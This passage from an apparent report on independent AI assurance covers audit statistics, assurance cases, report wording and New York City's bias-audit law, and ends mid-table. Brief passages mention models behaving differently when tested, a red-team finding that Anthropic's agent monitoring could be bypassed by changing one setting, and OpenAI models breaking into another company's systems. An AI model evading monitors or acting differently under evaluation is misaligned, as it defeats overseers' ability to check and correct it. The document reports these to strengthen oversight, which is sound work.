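If the tool passes 120 of 400 applicants in one group and 44 of 200 in another, the pass rates are 30% and 22%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.73. New York City's bias audits centre on this ratio. Medical researchers call the same statistic the relative risk, which *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* defines as the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome in two groups.

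The usual threshold for the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is 0.8. It comes from the "four-fifths rule" in 1978 hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission still publishes. Under those guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

The ratio of 0.73 is exact for these 600 applicants. If the assurer wants to know how the tool would treat similar applicants in future, the 600 are only a sample, and luck affects the result. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. If *a* of *m* applicants pass in one group and *b* of *n* in the other, the standard error of the logarithm is:

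√(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

Here the standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/44 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/400), or about 0.153. Multiplying it by 1.96, for 95% confidence, gives 0.301, and e^0.301 is about 1.35. Dividing the risk ratio, 0.733, by 1.35 gives the lower end of the interval, 0.54, and multiplying them gives the upper end, 0.99.

What the assurer may conclude depends on the exact claim:

| Claim | Conclusion |
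|---|---|
| The ratio among these applicants is at least 0.8 | False: it is 0.73 |
| The tool's pass rates differ between the groups by more than chance would explain | Supported, but only just: the interval stops short of 1 |
| The tool's long-run ratio is below 0.8 | Not shown: the interval extends above 0.8 |
| The tool's long-run ratio is at least 0.8 | Not shown: the interval extends well below 0.8 |

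The result is fragile. If one more applicant in the smaller group had passed, the interval would run from 0.56 to 1.01, and the assurer could no longer rule out equal treatment at this level of confidence. If four more had passed, the ratio would be exactly 0.8. The assurer should therefore report the counts and the interval as well as a verdict.

To show that the long-run ratio is below 0.8, the assurer would need about 12 times as many applicants (4,800 and 2,400) with the same pass rates. Where numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC guidelines let agencies consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. Pooling data in this way works only if the tool stayed the same throughout. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data if the group is underrepresented in the employer's workforce.

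The four-fifths rule and a significance test can give opposite results. If 5 of 10 applicants pass in one group and 3 of 10 in the other, the ratio of pass rates is 0.6, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 1.86, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If 6,000 of 20,000 pass in one group and 5,400 of 20,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.9, which meets the threshold. But the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.93, so the difference is statistically significant, and 600 fewer people passed in the second group. The guidelines allow for both cases. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant both statistically and practically.

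The ratio also depends on counting passes rather than rejections. A tool that passes 99% of one group and 90% of another has a comfortable ratio of 0.91, though it rejects people in the second group ten times as often. If nobody in one group passes, the formula fails because it divides by zero. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* warns against concluding that the sample was simply too small, since zero passes in one group and many in the other can be clear evidence of a difference.

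Before blaming the tool, the assurer should separate the jobs. These figures add up to the same totals as before:

| Job | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Shop staff | 80 of 200 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Head office | 40 of 200 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| Total | 120 of 400 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

Within each job, the tool passes both groups at the same rate. The overall gap arises because most of the second group applied for head office jobs, where the tool rejects more people. Equal overall rates can likewise hide unequal treatment within a job. The guidelines concern the selection process for a particular job, so the figures for each job are the ones to compare with the mark.

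A tool may be lawful even if it produces a clear gap in pass rates within one job. Under the guidelines, an employer can justify adverse impact by validating the procedure, for example with data showing that its scores predict job performance. An assurer who measured only pass rates can report adverse impact but has no basis for saying whether the tool is lawful.

The 0.8 threshold may soon lose its official backing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal results regardless of the employer's intent) are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The opinion does not amend the underlying statute or remove private and state-law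 claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An assurer can still use 0.8 as a criterion if the parties agree, but should state its source.

### A test for rare failures

When a failure is rare and serious, the assurer may see none at all in testing and must work out what that proves. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

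p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean trials, that gives just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, as with the school's chatbot. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for medical researchers, offers a formula that works at other confidence levels, such as 99%, where the 3 becomes about 4.6.

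| Bound on the failure rate | Trials with no failures, 95% confidence | Trials with one failure, 95% confidence | Trials with no failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 46,000 |

All these figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose an assurer tests a chatbot with 300 questions in English, but one in 20 real users writes in another language. The trials provide no evidence about how the chatbot performs for those users. If it failed every one of them, the overall failure rate could be about 6%, even though the test gave an upper bound of 1%. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which makes a pass weaker evidence.

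The trials must also be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions, each in ten slightly different wordings, and the chatbot treats the wordings alike, the assurer has only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to about 10%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a drug trial reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same advice applies to AI. If the people judging the chatbot's answers notice only half of the dangerous ones, and they find none in 300 trials, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 2%.

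A developer that finds one failure in 300 trials and repairs it can't count the other 299 as successes for the repaired system, because the repair created a new version. The assurer needs fresh trials of that version and should report the earlier run as well.

### An assurance case and its weakest link

Few developers can afford 30,000 trials with an expert judging each one, so they may try to justify a low failure rate partly by argument. An assurance case sets out such an argument by dividing a top-level claim into sub-claims and giving evidence for each. For example, a pharmacy might claim that customers receive a dangerous answer to at most one in 10,000 of the dosage questions they ask its chatbot.

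| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model gives a dangerous answer to at most 1 question in 100 | 300 questions from the pharmacy's telephone line, with no dangerous answers |
| A filter blocks at least 99 in 100 dangerous answers | 300 dangerous answers written by pharmacists, all blocked |
| Every answer goes through the filter | Code that releases an answer only after the filter approves it, and server records with no exceptions |

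Multiplying two bounds of 1 in 100 gives 1 in 10,000, apparently with 600 trials instead of 30,000. Even if all the evidence is sound, confidence in the result could be as low as 90%, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

Safety engineers test a case by looking for "defeaters", reasons part of it might fail. The examples in *Defeater Cards* (2026) include unsupported steps in the reasoning, known limitations of a test method, and evidence whose scope does not match the claim. The weakest step in the pharmacy's case is the multiplication, because it assumes that the filter blocks the model's own dangerous answers as reliably as it blocks the pharmacists'.

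The pharmacists wrote the kinds of mistakes that people make, such as adding a zero to a dose, but the model's mistakes may be stranger. If the pharmacy built the filter on the same model, both might confuse micrograms with milligrams for the same medicine, and the filter would approve the wrong dose. If the filter blocked only half of the model's dangerous answers, customers could receive one for every 200 questions, 50 times the rate in the claim.

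To repair the link, the assurer needs dangerous answers that the model itself produced. Collecting 300 of them from ordinary questions would take at least 30,000 questions if the model's failure rate is 1 in 100 or lower, so the saving disappears. It takes less work to have pharmacists search for questions that trip up the model and then run the bad answers through the filter. If the filter misses 3 out of 40, it almost certainly does not block 99 in 100. If it blocks all 40, it could still be missing about 7.5% of such answers, which would support only a much weaker claim of roughly 1 in 1,300. That claim also depends on the provoked answers resembling the ones ordinary customers would get.

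The figure in the top-level claim may itself be poorly supported. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000. The unresolved defeaters it lists include the fact that nobody had derived the target or assessed how confident to be in it. The pharmacy could base its own target on a measurement of how often its human staff give dangerous answers to the same questions.

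An assurance case lets critics see which assumptions to challenge, whereas a test report may not mention them. But a developer that writes its own case will naturally look for evidence that supports it, so someone else should challenge it. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater so that reviewers can check them. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

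### A framework for third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used their interviews to try out a complete method for third-party assurance, which they first published in January 2026. The method covers both how people built a system and the outcomes of each stage. They use "audit" for a narrower check that concentrates on outcomes, usually after release, and "assurance" for a broader one meant to help the organisation improve.

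The assurer starts with a responsibility matrix. Its rows are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities, and its columns are the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether AI is worthwhile to monitoring it in use. Each cell records how involved a group is at that stage, which helps the assurer decide whom to question about what. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because each group's involvement varies between systems.

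The interview protocol includes questions for each group. For example, the assurer asks leaders which alternatives to AI they considered, deployers how they would know when to withdraw a model, and affected people how they can comment on it. The assurer also collects data, code, models and documents.

The assurer then uses a maturity matrix with 41 subcategories, such as data collection, model choices and monitoring, and rates the process and the outcomes in each from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). For the monitoring process, a team that has not thought about monitoring gets a 1. To get a 4, it must cover all the critical aspects and plan regular interviews with users and affected people.

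The report template borrows from financial auditing. It has places for the scope, the interviewees, the evidence, the basis for the opinion and the recommendations, and it gives the whole system one of four ratings:

1. inadequate access to carry out the evaluation
2. adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations
3. the system meets the baseline but not best practice
4. the system meets best practice

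The weakest area determines the overall rating. One "lagging" subcategory caps the whole system's rating at 2, even if the other 40 are industry-leading. This prevents an organisation from making up for a missing emergency plan with excellent paperwork. However, missing paperwork lowers the rating as much as a missing emergency plan does, because all subcategories count equally.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One, a document-tagging tool, belonged to a private company with more than 1,000 employees, which had already scrapped it. The researchers learned from interviews with four employees that the business had pushed for the tool largely to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The company had also not properly consulted the tool's intended users.

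The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. Knowledge had also been lost because three successive teams had worked on the system. Because problems like these are easier to fix early, the researchers suggest that organisations with little money for assurance spend it before the system is built.

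Six practitioners then heard a roughly ten-minute presentation on the framework and commented on it. Three had worked at large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car maker, and one was a director of a non-profit. Most found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. They disagreed about how likely assurers were to make errors with it, and one warned that errors could be quite severe for a risky system. One expert thought the framework was too high-level, and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI.

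The interviews uncovered real problems, which is encouraging, but the results provide much less support for the ratings. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they could not properly test the half of the matrix that covers outcomes. The framework's rules would require an assurer without that material to give both systems a 1 for inadequate access.

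The trials were also not very independent of the design. The researchers used the first set of interviews to help write the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same system, so its fit is unsurprising. Members of the team ran both trials. They found the experts through their own contacts, industry organisations and referrals. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that funded the work. The researchers interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one end-user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

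Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and call for long-term studies that compare teams using the framework with teams that don't. Having two assurers rate the same system separately would be a cheaper first step. Much of the matrix depends on words such as "some" and "most", and if the two ratings differed widely, a buyer could learn little from either.

Organisations may not want the framework even if it works. One of the car maker's lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Both lawyers wanted assurers to form a continuing partnership with the developer. That might make the recommendations more useful, but an assurer who recommends a repair and rates it a year later would be reviewing their own advice.

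## Reporting to the organisation, to individuals and to the wider community

By the end of testing, the assurer knows far more about the system than any reader of the report will. A hospital board, a rejected job applicant and a journalist may all rely on the same short report, and an omission from it can mislead them as badly as a faulty test.

### What a report has to state

Under ISAE 3000, an assurer's report must identify the subject matter, the criteria and the level of assurance, state who is responsible for what, summarise the work and give a clear conclusion. Accountants wrote this list for all kinds of subjects, and it does not mention software versions or an expiry date. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose what they left out and why, including any access they were refused. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that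 the finding lapses when an assumption no longer holds.

A report on the triage tool might contain the following:

| Item | Example | What readers might assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter and version | Version 3.2 with the hospital's settings, and a nurse confirming each ranking | The report covers version 3.3 too |
| Criteria | The tool misses no more urgent patients than nurses do; "urgent" means intensive care or emergency surgery within 24 hours | "Urgent" means whatever they take it to mean |
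| Period | Patients who arrived from April to September 2026 | The tool copes with a winter flu season |
| Work done | The assurer reran the tool on 20,000 records of its own choosing | The assurer inspected everything, or only read the vendor's study |
| Access refused | The vendor withheld its earlier test results | The assurer saw all it asked for |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | Any level they like |
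| Conclusion | The tool met the criteria | The assurer recommends buying it |
| Exceptions | Too few patients needed an interpreter to judge how the tool treats them | The conclusion holds for every group |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, or the next change of version | The conclusion still holds |

ISAE 3000 also requires the assurer to keep the conclusion separate from any recommendations. If the two are mixed, a reader who reads "the hospital should train nurses more often" can't tell whether that is only advice or a reason to doubt the claim.

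### Four forms of conclusion

An assurer who accepts a claim in all material respects gives an "unmodified" conclusion. Otherwise, the form of the conclusion depends on whether the claim is wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how much of the claim the problem affects. Suppose the retail chain claims that recruiters reviewed at least 98% of the applications its tool rejected in the first half of 2026, and the assurer tries to check 300 randomly chosen rejections.

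| What the assurer finds | Form | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine review for all 300 | Unmodified | Recruiters reviewed at least 98% of rejections |
| Reviews everywhere except at one warehouse, which reviewed none and made 5% of the rejections | Qualified | Except at the warehouse, recruiters reviewed at least 98% of rejections |
| No review for 120 of the 300, spread across the whole chain | Adverse | Recruiters did not review at least 98% of rejections |
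| The chain has deleted five of the six months of logs | Refusal to conclude, which accountants call a disclaimer | The assurer could not get enough evidence and gives no conclusion |

If the chain had lost only two weeks of logs, a qualified conclusion might have been enough. Under ISAE 3000, an assurer who lacks evidence and also knows of a material error must describe both, so a company cannot use missing records to hide a bad result. The assurer may instead withdraw where the law allows it, and outsiders may then never learn that the work began.

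These examples give reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the model reports in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) use the double negative "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information is wrong. A hurried reader will take this to mean that the information is correct. The accountants therefore require the assurer to add that the level of assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

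After any of the four conclusions, even the adverse one, the chain could truthfully advertise that an outside firm had "independently audited" its tool.

### Claims that go further than the work

HireVue, an American company, sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one use case for its ready-made assessments, hiring people early in their careers. When HireVue (2021) announced the result, it quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the case "representative". But ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the case as "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", and says the audit did not cover the assessments HireVue builds for particular clients.

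Critics accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue replied that it had published the report, that its press release named the scenario, and that the case overlapped substantially with what most of its candidates go through. ORCAA had also encouraged it to pick a challenging case, so the rest of its products were not necessarily worse. HireVue deserves credit for publishing the report, because nobody could have spotted the discrepancy without it, but most people who see a press release never open the full report.

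Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners for stadiums and other venues, said that testers including a British government security agency had found its product highly effective. Silicon UK reports that the BBC found the agency does no such testing. Evolv changed its wording to say that a private firm, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the system, but the firm denied having validated it.

UK consumer law forbids a trader to claim that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not. The competition regulator can now enforce consumer law directly, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *AI Assurance* (2025) notes. The law is harder to apply to a claim that is vague rather than false. Suppose the developer of the school's chatbot commissions a limited engagement. The assurer reads the developer's test records, interviews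 its staff and holds 600 test conversations about self-harm, with no harmful replies. The developer then advertises its app as "independently audited and safe". An honest version takes five changes:

1. **Name the harm.** "Safe" covers every possible harm, and the assurer looked for one. The claim becomes "independently audited for harmful replies about self-harm".
2. **Name the product.** The assurer tested the release of 1 September 2026, in English, on teenagers' accounts. Parents of a child who writes in Spanish need to know that.
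3. **Give the result.** "Audited" describes an activity. On limited work, the assurer can say only that it "found nothing to suggest" too many harmful replies.
4. **Put a number on "too many".** The developer would like to say one in 1,000, but that would take about 3,000 clean conversations. With 600, the assurer can defend only one in 200.
5. **Explain "independently".** Readers should know who did the work and who paid.

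The resulting statement reads, "Firm X did limited work, paid for by the developer, on the 1 September 2026 release. It found nothing to suggest that the release gives harmful replies about self-harm in more than one in 200 English conversations on teenagers' accounts."

The developer's marketing staff will dislike this sentence, but it is short enough for a web page and specific enough for parents to challenge. If teenagers have 500,000 such conversations a year, a rate of one in 200 allows 2,500 harmful replies. Some parents will find that number unacceptable, and they could not have worked it out from the word "safe".

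### What a board or buyer needs

A board needs to know what is wrong, who will fix it, by when, and how to tell whether the fix worked. The finding must be specific enough to act on. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so anyone who changed a single setting could route an agent around it. An engineer can fix that and a board can ask for proof of the fix, but neither could do much with a finding as vague as "monitoring has gaps".

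ORCAA listed HireVue's remedies with a status for each, such as "in progress" or "planned", but no deadlines or named owners. A customer who read the report in 2021 could not tell when, or whether, HireVue would carry out a planned remedy. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on the status of each remedy.

The hospital should ask for a fuller entry, which might read: "The tool gave too low a rank to 9 of 60 patients who needed an interpreter. The vendor's chief engineer will correct this by 31 March. Until then, nurses will rank such patients without the tool. The assurer will retest it on new records in April." The contract can let the hospital withhold payment if the vendor misses the deadline.

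A vendor may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, for instance if the repair would create a worse fault elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish their reasons for rejecting key recommendations, their plans for those they accept, and regular progress updates. They also warn that a company may press an evaluator to leave a near miss out of a summary because nobody was hurt. A board should insist on hearing about near misses, since they reveal a weak control while there is still time to strengthen it. If managers resist, the assurer needs a sound escalation procedure that allows it to report directly to the board.

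### What an affected individual needs

A rejected job applicant first needs to know that a system was involved. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool, and to name the characteristics it will assess. Employers must also publish a summary of the latest bias audit. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require employers to offer one, so a candidate who distrusts the tool may have no alternative except not applying.

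From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to give similar notice when they use a system on the Act's high-risk list to make, or help make, decisions about people. Some companies already do more than the law requires. After its audit, HireVue added messages telling candidates whether an algorithm is evaluating them, according to ORCAA.

The individual also needs a plain account of what somebody checked. The retail chain could write:

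"We use software to rank applications. In May 2026 an outside firm, which we paid, compared how often the software passes men and women. The firm did not check for bias by age or disability, or whether the software picks good staff. A recruiter reads every application before we reject it. If you think we made a mistake, you can write to our head of recruitment within 30 days. Someone who was not involved in the first decision will reply within 14 days."

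A general account of a system does not explain one person's result. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The explanation could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the credit agency believed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show those secrets to the authority or court, which would decide what she could see.

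Finally, the complaint has to reach someone who can change the decision. Whoever handles it has to look at the application itself, because a clean assurance report does not show that a particular decision was right. If the chain's tool rejects 12,000 applications a month and 1% of the rejections are mistakes, 120 people a month have a valid complaint, even though the tool may have passed every test.

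If a complaint exposes a fault in the system, the organisation should also look for other people affected by it. In 2020 the Australian government promised to repay A$721 million collected through Robodebt to about 373,000 people, without making each of them prove an error. A missed job is harder to restore than money, and the chain may be able to offer only a fresh review, an interview for the next vacancy or compensation.

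### What the wider community needs

Outsiders can ask for a system's test results only if they know the system exists, so public scrutiny starts with a list of systems in use. In November 2021 the UK government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe how and why they use algorithmic tools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes cases that show the need for the standard, including the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020 and unfairly favoured private schools.

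The template for the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has two tiers, a short one for general readers and a longer one for specialists. It covers tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives the examples of a model that scores people's eligibility for benefits and a chatbot on a council's website. Central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them must publish their records, under a policy that also sets out exemptions and how to handle sensitive information.

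The register had just over 70 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service, which runs it. By the end of that year, departments had published a record for every tool within its scope that they had identified as of March. The total had reached 125 when the OECD article appeared in 2026. This is progress for a scheme that began voluntarily, but departments could publish only what they had identified, and the year-end target excluded their associated public bodies.

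Each department also writes the record for its own tool, so the register is not independent assurance. Its main value is that journalists, charities and members of parliament now know which tools to ask about. Canada similarly keeps its public bodies' impact assessments in one place. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no consistency in what private companies publish, or even in whether they reveal that an assessment took place.

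The community also needs results it can compare. The Markup reported in 2021 that audit reports were almost always under nondisclosure agreements, so companies could not learn from each other's audits. Publishing the reports would not be enough, because it would also spread any misleading results. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, observes that a carelessly designed audit can give a misleading picture.

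Each public summary of the triage tool should give the version, the definition of "urgent" and the raw counts. Readers can then combine results from different hospitals, which they could not do with one-word verdicts such as "satisfactory". If one hospital reports that the tool missed 12 of 200 urgent patients, the true miss rate could be between about 3.5% and 10%. If ten similar hospitals using the same version and definition together report 120 misses in 2,000, the range narrows to between 5% and 7%.

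### Letting affected people help set the criteria

The people a system affects should help decide which risks matter, as well as point them out. For the HireVue audit, ORCAA asked everyone with a stake in the software, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" They included HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher, and groups that spoke for neuro-atypical candidates and candidates from minorities. ORCAA then arranged the concerns in a grid and worked out with HireVue which would be a "dealbreaker" for somebody.

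Candidates now see a video showing how the games work before they play. HireVue also arranged free practice assessments for students at some colleges and began to study whether a speaker's accent affects the score.

One change shows how hard it is to tell whether participation helped. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little for the software to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this share differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the software score them, which closed the gap. But this meant that a human no longer reviewed those candidates' videos, and ORCAA did not report whether the candidates did better or worse as a result. ORCAA had not verified any of these changes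 itself, and HireVue had made several of its improvements before the audit began.

In this case outsiders raised concerns, and the company and its auditor decided what to do about them. The panel of patients, doctors and nurses in the NHS's impact assessment has a stronger role, since it helps to rank the risks. Even people with a formal role may be overruled. Before trialling Smart Check, a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate, Amsterdam consulted a council that included welfare recipients. The council opposed the model, but the city went ahead in 2023 and dropped it only when the trial showed bias and disappointing accuracy, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

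An organisation that wants more than comments from affected people could let them decide a specific question before testing begins. The parents might set the chatbot's pass mark. Patients could decide how many extra people the triage tool may wrongly send to the front of the queue to catch one more who is seriously ill.

### Full publication or redaction

Charnock and colleagues describe four degrees of openness: publishing nothing, announcing that an assessment took place, publishing a summary and publishing a detailed report. An announcement alone may be worse than publishing nothing, because readers may assume the result was good. Readers of a summary learn the conclusion but can't judge the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports on frontier developers at least every quarter.

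Some of what an assurer sees in confidence should stay out of the published report, at least for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But an unfavourable finding is nearly always commercially sensitive. Evaluators should therefore decide the final text, as Charnock and colleagues propose, and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusion.

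In practice, redactions have been handled more loosely. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, they explained the significance of the redactions. But under the terms of the investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. In a wider report on several developers, METR said it had left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

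Some developers might agree to an assessment only if they can block publication. Suppose ten companies commission assessments, four have serious problems, and three of those four block publication. The public sees seven reports, one of them bad, and concludes that about 14% of companies have serious problems instead of 40%. If companies must still disclose that an assessment took place, readers at least know that three reports are missing and can take that into account.

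Fear of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to commission candid reports. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that lawyers worry about losing "plausible deniability" if an audit finds a problem their client can't fix, and that this is the most common reason she isn't hired. The fear is realistic. After a huge data breach in 2019, the American bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant, hoping to keep it confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The court reasoned that the bank would have needed such a report for business purposes anyway, and noted that the bank had shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators. The more widely a company circulates a report so that people can act on it, the harder it is to argue that the report was only legal advice.

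This is a weak argument for secrecy, however. A company that learns of a fault and repairs it can use the report in its defence. A company that learned of a fault and did nothing has the most to fear, but the people it harmed have a good claim to the evidence. The danger that companies will avoid looking for faults is more serious, but it mainly affects voluntary assessments. Illinois's frontier developers, for example, will have to commission an audit and publish a redacted copy.

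Lawmakers who want assurance reports to be both public and candid could adapt a rule from aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on air accidents, but federal law bars anyone from using them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Courts can still admit the investigators' factual records. A similar rule for AI would let a company publish an assurer's harshest conclusions without having them used as evidence against it in such a lawsuit. An injured person would have to prove the fault with other evidence, but would know from the report where to look.

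## What is known about whether independent assurance works

A candid public report is of little use if the organisation never fixes the fault it describes. Whether independent assurance works comes down to four questions:

1. Do the organisations that need a check get one?
2. Do the checks find real faults?
3. Do the organisations fix those faults?
4. Do the people affected suffer less harm, or trust the system with better reason?

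Losses at each stage compound. Suppose assurers check 60% of faulty systems and find half the faults in them, and organisations fix half of what the assurers find. Only 15% of the faults then get fixed. Most research on AI assurance covers one or two of these stages, so a good result in one study does not show that assurance works overall.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers to get yearly bias audits of their hiring tools, publish summaries and notify candidates. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

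The law applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how many employers visibly complied. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

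The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have put the report where the students didn't look. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send notices to applicants privately and the students did not apply for jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law. The sample also leaned towards employers of graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

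The audits that employers did post contained 386 impact ratios, which compare groups' pass rates, and only nine were below the usual threshold of 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers may also be withholding bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit can cost less than posting it, since Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost far more.

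For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than nine in 386, partly because it counts whole audits rather than individual ratios. The earlier reports had about 30 ratios each, and a single low one is enough to put a whole audit in the 53%.

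The audits could also have missed many disparities between groups, because in 83% of them the sex or ethnic group of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 40 of 100 known applicants in one group passed, compared with half of the best-performing group, a ratio of 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown background all belonged to the first group and failed, its pass rate would really be 33% and the ratio 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for every ratio they could and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, 28% were below 0.8.

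In some audits, the auditors used no real applicants and made up scores with a random-number function, which gives every group about the same pass rate no matter how biased the tool is. Many employers also seem to have stopped after one audit, or stopped posting their audits. Researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

The city did little to catch such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. Enforcement relies on complaints, but three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the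 city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs to comply with the law. But the Center for Democracy and Technology judges the law's scope too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

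### What AI developers do with outsiders' findings

Developers of frontier models do most of the checking themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. It classes 68% of the evaluations as internal, and some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Outsiders also publish their own findings, so researchers can study what companies do next. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026).

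| Step in the analysis | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
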